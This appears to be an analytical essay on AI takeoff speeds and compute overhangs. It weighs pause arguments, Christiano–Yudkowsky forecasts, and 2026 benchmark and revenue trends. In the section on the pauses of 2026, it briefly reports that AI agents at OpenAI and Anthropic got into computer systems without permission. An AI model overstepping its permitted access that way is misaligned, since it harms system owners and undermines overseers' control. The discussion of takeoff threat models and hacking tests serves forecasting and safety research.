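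Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the constraint because people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, but the gap between this figure and METR's roughly twofold speed-up suggests that much of the extra coding speed is lost at later stages.

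AI may help rivals copy published ideas sooner. Anthropic says that success on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. A laboratory with such a tool could check a competitor's paper overnight, though it would still need a training run to use a new architecture.

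Experiments are a harder constraint than coding, because they need chips. Davidson's model allows for this with a standard economic formula in which a shortage of one input limits how much the other can achieve. With the value he chose for that limit, and giving researchers and computing equal weight for the sake of illustration:

Research output = (½ × researchers^−0.5 + ½ × computing^−0.5)^−2

If the amount of computing stays the same, ten times as many researchers produce 2.3 times the output, and a hundred times as many produce 3.3 times. An unlimited number could at most quadruple it. Nobody knows whether AI research is this constrained. Cunningham and colleagues report that they found only one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, and that it was inconclusive.

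Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no increase in people or computing. In their model, it could if:

Return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and rises 6.5 points when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient. The return to research is the ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. Each extra point on the index would then have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

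Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value could be even lower. But 9 per cent is an average over the 16 points, and they expect the latest points to be worth more than the earlier ones.

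The conclusion also depends on how fast methods improve. The nine economists used a rate of threefold a year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimate of 9 per cent. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

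Even past the threshold, the acceleration may not last. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Suppose half the cost of training depends on software that AI can improve and half on things it can't. Making the first half ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and no improvement to that half can cut the total by more than 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until it is limited by the part that AI can't improve.

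Such a spurt can end quickly, as it did in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some gains cheaply but made little more progress after the first few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches.

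On this view, AI agents use up easy improvements faster than people would, which leaves fewer to find later. But a more capable agent can find improvements that were too hard for earlier ones, so each new model could quickly bring easy gains across many problems. A company can use a faster program the day it is found, while a better way to train a base model has to wait for the next large training run.

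## When companies or governments hold development back

The profit argument holds only if companies are free to use the improvements they find. A law can forbid this, a safety rule can delay it, and managers can decide to stop. Improvements may then pile up, however profitable they would be, and reach users all at once when the restriction ends.

Christiano accepts that holding back the use of AI could lead to a sudden jump. In September 2021 Yudkowsky asked him whether his forecast of a gradual speed-up in AI research would fail if AI sped up everything except the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano answered that his forecast was about the whole field's output, including any bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers permanently held that output back. Yudkowsky and Christiano record that he then called a hard (very fast) takeoff "very likely" if people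 refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research "and then one day they become willing".

Suppose AI could double the speed of research today and quadruple it in two years, but a rule keeps AI out of laboratories until then. Without the rule, research would have sped up in stages that people could watch. Instead, it jumps to four times its ordinary speed on the day the rule ends.

### A six-month halt in training

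In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some critics replied that a pause would leave the world worse off, because companies would have more computing power to use at once when it ended.

How much more depends on what companies do in the meantime. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fivefold a year and keeps growing during the halt:

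Computing power at the end = 5^0.5 = 2.2 times the amount at the start

If companies cut their chip purchases by three-quarters because they can't use the chips for larger training runs, their computing power will grow by 31 per cent in six months instead of 124 per cent. Research on small models may continue, and if methods become three times as efficient each year, they will be 1.7 times as efficient after six months.

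| What companies do during the halt | Computing power at the end | Combined gain if research continues |
|---|---|---|
| Keep buying chips as before | 2.2 times | 3.9 times |
| Cut purchases by three-quarters | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Buy no chips | unchanged | 1.7 times |

The top row is probably closest to the truth for a six-month halt, because companies order chips and start buildings well in advance. In a halt of several years, they would have time to cancel those orders and construction projects. In either case, companies could use any new chips to answer customers' questions, then move them to training when the halt ended.

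Catching up to the old trend after a six-month halt doesn't count as a sudden jump, but six months of progress would still arrive in one step, with no slightly weaker models for people to study first. Models would rise above the old trend only if gains built up faster during the halt than before it.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of AI progress after a halt ends. In one, laboratories catch up to where they would have been without the halt. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the halt. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, partly because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. AI products also bring in money, staff and user data, all of which would grow more slowly during a halt.

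One way to judge whether AI development would catch up quickly after a pause or only resume at its old rate is to ask how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. At a threefold improvement a year, the methods of 2018 were about 80 times less efficient than those of 2022, so the model would probably have been much worse than GPT-4, and extra chips alone can't replace lost years of research. A company that stopped on its own would keep most of its lead if it could catch up quickly, but if it only resumed at the old rate, a six-month halt would set it back six months.

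### What each kind of restriction leaves behind

| What the restriction stops | What keeps growing | What is waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, research on small models, better harnesses | A hardware overhang, and methods nobody has used at full size |
| Making or buying advanced chips | Methods | Few idle chips, but perhaps methods that need more of them |
| Research on new methods | Chips and the size of training runs | Untried ideas, some of them now cheaper to test |
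| Release to customers | Nearly everything inside the company | Finished models that the public has not seen |
| Using AI in AI research | AI's ability to do research | A sudden increase in the speed of research |

A limit on training is the standard example of a rule that creates an overhang. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. On those figures, the chips for a single training run could run 1,250 copies of the model, and a limit on training doesn't reduce that number. But the limit could shrink a different overhang, the unused ability in existing models. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected companies that couldn't train larger models to put more work into the ones they had, which would use up some of that ability.

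Limits on chips create much less overhang. Another reader of the same essay pointed out that if a large chip factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as they could with software. AI Impacts also notes that making computing power more expensive clearly creates no overhang.

If a government restricts only release, companies can keep improving their models in private. Yudkowsky imagines a company whose technology can drive a car perfectly but ends the world a few years before regulators approve the company's cars. Christiano thought self-driving cars would already be common by then, so it mattered more whether companies could add improvements to cars that regulators had already approved. In *AI Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan warns that limiting who may have powerful AI makes shocks "much more sudden" when they do occur. He is warning about the effect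 on society, which could be abrupt even if ability had grown smoothly inside a few companies.

Some readers of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* feared that a limit on large language models would push researchers towards a different kind of AI that needed less computing power. If Byrnes is right that one graphics card could run such an AI, a limit based on the size of training runs would not stop researchers from building it.

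### The claim that pauses defeat themselves

People who oppose a pause often say that the overhang would cancel its benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in February 2023. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued for releasing ever stronger systems one after another, so that people and institutions have time to adapt. He also favoured reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI generally smarter than humans) soon, because he thought short timelines were more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*).

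Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that companies could still greatly increase their computing power over the next few years, so AGI that arrived very soon would arrive while the overhang was large. Another took Altman to mean that if everyone stopped work for ten years, AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that "ten years" could mean either ten years of steady work leading to AGI or a ten-year stop after which developers build AGI almost at once. Unused computing power builds up mainly during a stop, so Altman's reasoning gives developers a reason not to stop but little reason to hurry.

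Altman's own plans also seemed to conflict with his argument about overhangs. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* made this criticism after he set out to raise money for chip manufacturing. Altman could reply that new chips create no overhang if developers use them immediately, but the chips would still speed up progress, and he had called a slower takeoff safer in an earlier statement. That statement also supports an agreement among the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models, so he did not oppose all restraint.

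*Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives the fullest reply to the claim that pauses are self-defeating. A pause delays progress directly and creates an overhang only as a side effect, so anyone who claims the side effect is larger should show why. The essay argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything progress requires, including chips, research and skilled staff. Some of the remaining steps also have to happen in order, and might take nearly as long after a pause as before it.

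A reader disputed this with an estimate for a three-year pause. He assumed three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, equally fast progress in methods, and budgets that doubled every year:

64 × 64 × 8 = about 32,000 times as much effective computing power

The hardware figure is too high, because Nvidia usually releases a new generation about every two years. With one and a half generations in three years, hardware improves eightfold and the total falls to about 4,000. That is still enormous, but most of it comes from methods and budgets, which the essay expects a pause to slow. The reader's better point was that demand for chips doesn't come only from large training runs. Nvidia also sells to gamers, and companies would still need chips to run their existing models.

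Since then, AI companies have paid for new chip production and even to restart closed nuclear power stations. Much of the hardware in use today exists because AI kept improving, so a pause in 2023 would have left less of it available afterward. This supports the essay's view of long pauses, but the reader is probably closer to the truth about short pauses and pauses that cover only the largest models.

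A pause could still do harm if it shortened the period when researchers can study very capable systems. Suppose the final period before superintelligence would last two years without a pause, but only one year after a three-year pause. Safety researchers would gain three years with weaker models and lose one with stronger models. The pause would then be a net loss only if that one year were worth more to safety research than the three years gained.

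How a restriction ends matters as much as how long it lasts. According to AI Impacts, a limit could disappear suddenly, for example because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. Raising the limit gradually would avoid a sudden jump. After the six-month halt in the example, regulators could let training runs grow by 31 per cent a month instead of the usual 14. Developers would return to the old trend after another six months, with intermediate models along the way.

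### Catch-up growth in other technologies

If pauses usually led to rapid catch-up, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress, taken from a database of 135 technologies and the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' survey of jumps. The researcher looked for a clear trend interrupted by a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the trend, and found no good example.

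The land speed record came closest to a sudden jump from an overhang. Cars stopped setting records in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people had much money at stake, which may be why nobody built a jet car sooner.

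Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, since progress paused and then fully returned to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, as the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion of the search, concludes that something similar might have happened to the US Navy's total tonnage between the world wars, but not to that of other great powers. Tonnage also depends more on international politics than on technology.

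There is also little sign that technologies catch up after legal bans end. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, though the researcher couldn't find figures for the cost of making it. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then resumed them under stricter rules. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until regulation helped to reverse the trend. Its supporters now hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, but extrapolating the 1960s trend to today gives a millionfold fall.

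AI Impacts suggests three reasons why catch-up is rare: governments seldom lift a restriction completely, investors and talented people leave a field that seems to have no future, and suppliers make fewer improvements when a major customer stops buying. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would leap forward after a ban of many years, but they apply much less to a company that stops for a month, because its staff, investors and suppliers all expect it to start again. The search also found few bans that ended cleanly, so it is better evidence of how rarely the conditions for catch-up arise than of what happens when they do.

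### Whether to bring out abilities early

A company can also hold back by choosing not to look for unused abilities. In early 2023, Christiano discussed the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided the technique, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

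Critics at the AI company Conjecture replied that nobody can separate closing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. They argued that each newly discovered ability might be the dangerous one, and that developers will build it into later models sooner. They gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, saying progress was drastically slower while only a small circle of AI Dungeon players knew about it. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect. In his view, the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and people at the laboratories had already discussed it many times.

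Several readers pointed out an error in the critics' further argument that a small gain now compounds into a much earlier catastrophe. If ability doubles every eight months, doubling it today brings every later milestone forward by only eight months.

Christiano guessed that if AI had reached today's apparent level of capability a year earlier, the most dangerous systems would arrive only about half a year earlier, because building chips and training researchers would still take time. People would lose a year now but regain half of it later, when progress would be slower than it otherwise would have been.

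Value of a later year at which the two balance = years lost now ÷ years regained later = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 present years

If faster progress now took away a year and only a quarter of a year came back later, a later year would have to be worth four present ones to make up for the loss. Christiano thinks later years are worth considerably more because researchers will then be able to study the dangerous systems, or something close to them. He still concluded that faster progress had probably become harmful overall around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than people who ignore the overhang believe.

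Another reader thought that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early attracts no extra money or ideas. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, fails the second condition because its success set off a race among companies and a surge of investment. Some of that would have come later anyway, but the reaction to ChatGPT suggests that Christiano's estimate of half a year could be too low.

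### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their AI agents got into computer systems without permission.

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks.

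In late September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

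Other work continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released two new models that month. Two weeks is also too short for companies to change their orders for chips and buildings.

The August pauses were too small to test the overhang argument. If a company's computing power grows fivefold a year, it grows 6 per cent in two weeks. On an index that rises 15 points a year, catching up fully after two weeks would add about 0.6 points, little more than the 0.4 points by which Epoch AI's scores for a single older model have differed between editions of its index.

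The models released after the pause show no clear leap. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's index, and its developers had probably done most of its training before the pause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, scored 58 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, five points above the leading models of two weeks earlier. That is a large step, but Artificial Analysis had only just revised the index, so there was no long trend to compare it with. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which could explain a high score even if no backlog of progress built up during the pause.

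GPT-6.1 Astra may provide a better test. If OpenAI's models improve by 15 points a year and it normally releases one every four months, skipping a release makes the next public model 10 points better than the last one instead of 5. But the next model would be that good on schedule only if OpenAI kept improving its models in the meantime, and its September pause stops much of the training it would need.

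## What AI progress from 2021 to 2026 shows

In 2021 and early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky made two forecasts specific enough to check. Christiano sketched how much money OpenAI's Codex would earn, and the two made a bet about a mathematics contest. Test scores since then can also be used to judge whether AI has progressed in sudden jumps, though the answer depends on which scores one uses.

### The forecast for Codex

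When OpenAI released Codex in August 2021, Christiano thought it was a far better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. In his September exchange with Yudkowsky, he guessed that its revenue would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Five doublings from $10 million would bring annual revenue to $320 million in 2026.

In his published discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky declined to predict a specific growth curve for the AI programming tool they were considering. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He did expect several jumps in its abilities, and some imitators. They discussed a bet that Christiano would win if the tool's income rose along a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier", but they never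 settled how to measure jumpiness. Christiano conceded that the test might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers take time to adopt a tool, so sales can rise slowly even when abilities jump.

Sales exceeded the figure in Christiano's sketch early on. In early 2024, Microsoft, which owns the coding site GitHub, reported more than 1.3 million paying subscribers for GitHub Copilot, an assistant first built on Codex. At the individual plan's price of $10 a month, that would be about $156 million a year, compared with less than $60 million in the sketch. That July, Microsoft said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it.

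The best figures for the whole market come from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which surveys American companies and adds up vendors' sales. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc.?* reports Menlo's 2025 estimate of $4 billion, seven times the 2024 figure. Rojas (2026) reports the firm's 2026 estimate in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*.

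| Year | Christiano's sketch for Codex | Companies' spending on AI coding tools | Spending ÷ sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $80 million | about $570 million | 7 |
| 2025 | $160 million | $4 billion | 25 |
| 2026 | $320 million | $34 billion | 106 |

At one doubling a year, a market that began at $10 million in 2021 would have reached $34 billion in late 2032, but it reached that size more than six years earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Christiano, because he was talking about one company's model and the table covers every company's. But Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's current Codex, a newer product with the old name, together account for $24 billion, so the forecast would still be too low under a narrower comparison. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, but its estimate would have to be a hundred times too high to change the result.

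Christiano did better on the shape of the curve. Spending grew sevenfold in 2025 and 7.7-fold in 2026, which is close to a steady exponential, though much steeper than he expected. But two yearly growth rates can't establish that the path was smooth, and the main products moved far more abruptly than the market did. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in May 2025. Willison (2026) quotes the company's February 2026 announcement that the product's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level on 1 January. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts it above $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June, but doesn't make clear where the monthly figures come from. If those figures are right, annualised revenue grew at least elevenfold in about half a year. Growth then slowed to 5.2 per cent in the four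 weeks to 10 August, a pace that would double revenue in a year.

Claude Code resembles the sort of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind, except that it came in a crowded field. It began as one employee's side project and spread so fast inside Anthropic that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked whether engineers were being forced to use it (Ghaffary, *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*). Christiano had told Yudkowsky he would be seriously challenged by big applications that came from clever insights in uncrowded fields (Christiano and Yudkowsky), but by 2025 coding tools were a crowded field in which Copilot and Cursor were already popular. Cursor also kept growing. Its annualised revenue doubled in three months to more than $2 billion in February 2026, according to Techzine's *Jaaromzet AI-codeerhulp Cursor bereikt 2 miljard dollar*.

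Claude Code's earnings also pass Christiano's test for surprise, which is whether $X of research yields much more than $X. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the company's revenue and operating losses, which together imply that it spent about $3.4 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue of $14 billion from one product is a fine return on $16 billion, but well short of the tenfold return that he said wouldn't surprise him in a case chosen because it had worked. (The $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, came mostly from accounting charges linked to the company's rising valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million.)

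Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense, so *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' revenues together. Combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Combined growth accelerated, but much more steadily than growth at Anthropic alone, where yearly revenue rose about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025.

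Yudkowsky deserves little credit for any of this, because his expectations allowed for stagnation, a leap and most things in between. Christiano made a definite forecast and badly underestimated how fast a useful AI product could grow. His error matters for the profit argument because investors have much less time to react to a weak early version when the market grows sevenfold a year than when it doubles.

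### The Olympiad bet

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held yearly, the world's best school-age mathematicians have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky that came up in November 2021. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI system built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but thought a silver or bronze medal considerably more likely than gold.

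In 2024 Google's specialised AlphaProof system solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five, all but the hardest, which was just enough for gold. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* said its model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. OpenAI also claimed that the model used only general-purpose techniques (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Christiano accepted that he had lost the bet.

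The bet was worth one bit of credit, meaning that a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's:

Change in the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster = 16% ÷ 8% = 2

Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, they would have moved only to 52 per cent for Christiano, because both men thought this was likely. Even the two-to-one shift is probably too large. A commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another commenter, who also took Yudkowsky's side of the bet, believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16 per cent. A forecaster could have made the better prediction without sharing any of Yudkowsky's views about sudden jumps.

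Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on when people decide to put engineering effort into a problem than on gradual scaling. But he also said he would learn little from it about whether crowded fields progress smoothly, since few people had worked on theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. By 2025, however, at least two of the richest laboratories were trying for gold, and they solved the same five problems in the same month. This fits his view that leading projects advance roughly together once they take up a problem.

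The medal may not have marked a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates the hardest problems at about 50. The models solved the five problems rated 25 or lower and missed the sixth, which was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from that year's American olympiad. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems this easy, so models of the same ability could easily have missed gold in another year. Epoch AI was impressed instead by the models' reliability, since they had one submission each and made no logical slip in five long proofs.

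Some of the ability was also available earlier in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. With a harness that let it choose among many attempts, the model solved one of the medium problems and came close on two others. A professor at UCLA claimed that it reached full gold-medal performance with a harness alone. Nobody had independently verified this when Epoch AI wrote, but if he was right, a released model had an overhang, and a few weeks of work were enough to bring it to gold-medal level.

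### A steady index on a steeper slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, measures AI ability more directly than revenue or medals do, and it covers most of the period.

| Model | Date | Index | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

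Epoch AI, which fits its trend to many more models than these four, estimates that the frontier has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At 15 points a year from GPT-5, the frontier would have reached about 166.3 when Astra came out. Astra scored 0.7 points higher, which put it about half a month ahead of the trend. At 14 points a year, it was a month and a half ahead. By this measure, there was no sudden jump at either rate, even though Astra followed one of the largest surges of investment in the history of technology.

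The trend itself had changed, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Over the 29 months to September 2026, the faster rate added some 17 points, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate, and no single release accounted for that gain. Reasoning training probably explains part of the change, although progress had begun to speed up some months before o1 appeared.

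If reasoning training did draw on abilities that base models already had, that overhang took two years to turn into higher scores, as Christiano would expect. A sceptic can reply that someone who extrapolated the trend in early 2024 would have had no warning that it would change, and their forecast would now be off by two years. For a government deciding when to prepare, that error is as serious as a sudden jump of two years' progress, except that the government had time to notice the error growing.

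### Tests that moved abruptly

Scores on individual benchmarks, by contrast, can jump within months. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, in the Standard harness (it scored 99.9 per cent in the other harness). On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 per cent 14 months later, then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

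FrontierMath's two figures aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so some early scores may have been too low. But corrections can't account for a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent.

A larger distortion comes from the percentage scale. A score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve. A common way to model this is:

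Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a model's ability starts 4 units below the difficulty of a test and rises by 2 units every three months.

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 9 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 12 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

Ability improves equally in every row, but the score seems to jump in the middle of the year and stall at the end. A vague measure has a similar effect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI that improves steadily. Someone who could only tell a stupid machine from a clever one would see no change in it for years, and then a sudden jump.

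The effect is large enough to create or remove a jump on ARC-AGI-3. From March to July, the best score rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month. Astra then added 32.5 points in under six weeks, which would have taken more than four months at that rate, so it was about three months ahead of trend. But if we use the formula to convert the scores back into ability, Astra's gain equals only about 1.2 months of the earlier progress and took 1.4 months, so the jump disappears. Neither result is very reliable, because the trend is based on only two scores and the formula doesn't account for the points models lose on ARC-AGI-3 for wasted moves.

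The rise from 0.50 to 30 per cent can't be measured this way, because the test was new and had no earlier trend. Two models can also both score near zero even if one is close to succeeding at the games and the other is years away.

Test designers make such leaps more likely. A benchmark isn't useful to them if current models already pass it, or if it is so hard that models will make no progress on it for a decade, so they design tests that are slightly too hard for current models. Scores on most new benchmarks therefore start near the bottom of the S-curve, just before the steep part. Leaps on famous tests would be common even if underlying ability rose at a constant rate.

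Some abrupt results come from measures with no fixed upper limit. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AISI, 2026) estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes an expert, and reports that two models exceeded the trend. But few long tasks exist, so a handful of extra successes can change the estimate a lot.

### How a smooth total can hide leaps in its parts

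Suppose an index averages ten tests, and models go from 5 to 95 per cent on each test within six months. Each jump adds 9 points to the index. If the jumps start two months apart, the index climbs steadily, by about 4.5 points a month for most of the two years this takes, even though scores on every test jump. If all ten jumps started together, the index would rise by 90 points in six months.

Epoch AI's index is more sophisticated than an average because it estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, but it still largely smooths out leaps that happen at different times. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is steadier than Anthropic's alone for much the same reason.

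A smooth index is therefore good evidence that no recent change improved nearly everything at once. That counts against the kind of overhang Byrnes and Yudkowsky worry about most, in which one missing idea brings a wide range of abilities at the same time. A smooth index is weak evidence about any particular skill, because an AI could become able to design a dangerous virus between one release and the next while the index moved by a fraction of a point.

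The index could also miss a broad leap if its tests had run out of hard questions, as Astra's last FrontierMath problem illustrates. A model twice as good at mathematics could score no higher on that test, and its improvement would show only if the index included a harder one.

### METR's time horizons

METR tries to avoid the ceiling by measuring time instead of a percentage. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to finish a range of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same ones. They fit a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 figures, that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

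The OpenAI researcher who announced the Olympiad result used a rougher version of the same idea. He estimated that top contestants need about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, one minute for a problem from the next harder benchmark, ten for the AIME and 100 for the Olympiad. Each test that AI mastered therefore took people ten times as long per problem as the one before.

The horizon grew about 3.4-fold, or 1.75 doublings, in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. Whether that was a jump depends almost entirely on the trend it is compared with.

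| Trend | Time per doubling | What 1.75 doublings are worth | Ahead of trend after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 5 months | about 1 month behind |

Opus 4.6 was half a year ahead of the trend over the longest record, but slightly behind the most recent trend. Most of the difference reflects the faster progress since 2024, which several models in a row had already shown, so the lower rows are the better comparison. METR's March 2026 correction matters less because it cut recent values by at most 20 per cent, which is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress.

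METR then put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks long enough to find the length at which such a model fails half the time. If the true horizon was 16 hours, the gain over Opus 4.6's 12 hours was 0.4 of a doubling, or under two months of progress, which would be exactly on trend. If it was 48 hours, Mythos Preview gained two doublings, or eight months of progress, within a month or two of Opus 4.6. The published figure is consistent with both. Longer tasks would settle the question, but someone has to write them and pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

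### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model of April 2026, is the most disputed candidate for a recent jump. The case for a jump rests mainly on hacking. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. For both models, the test left out the browser's sandbox, a defence that a real attacker would also have to get past. UK AISI also found Mythos Preview above its trend, but the only other model it found above trend was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a rival was close behind if this was a jump.

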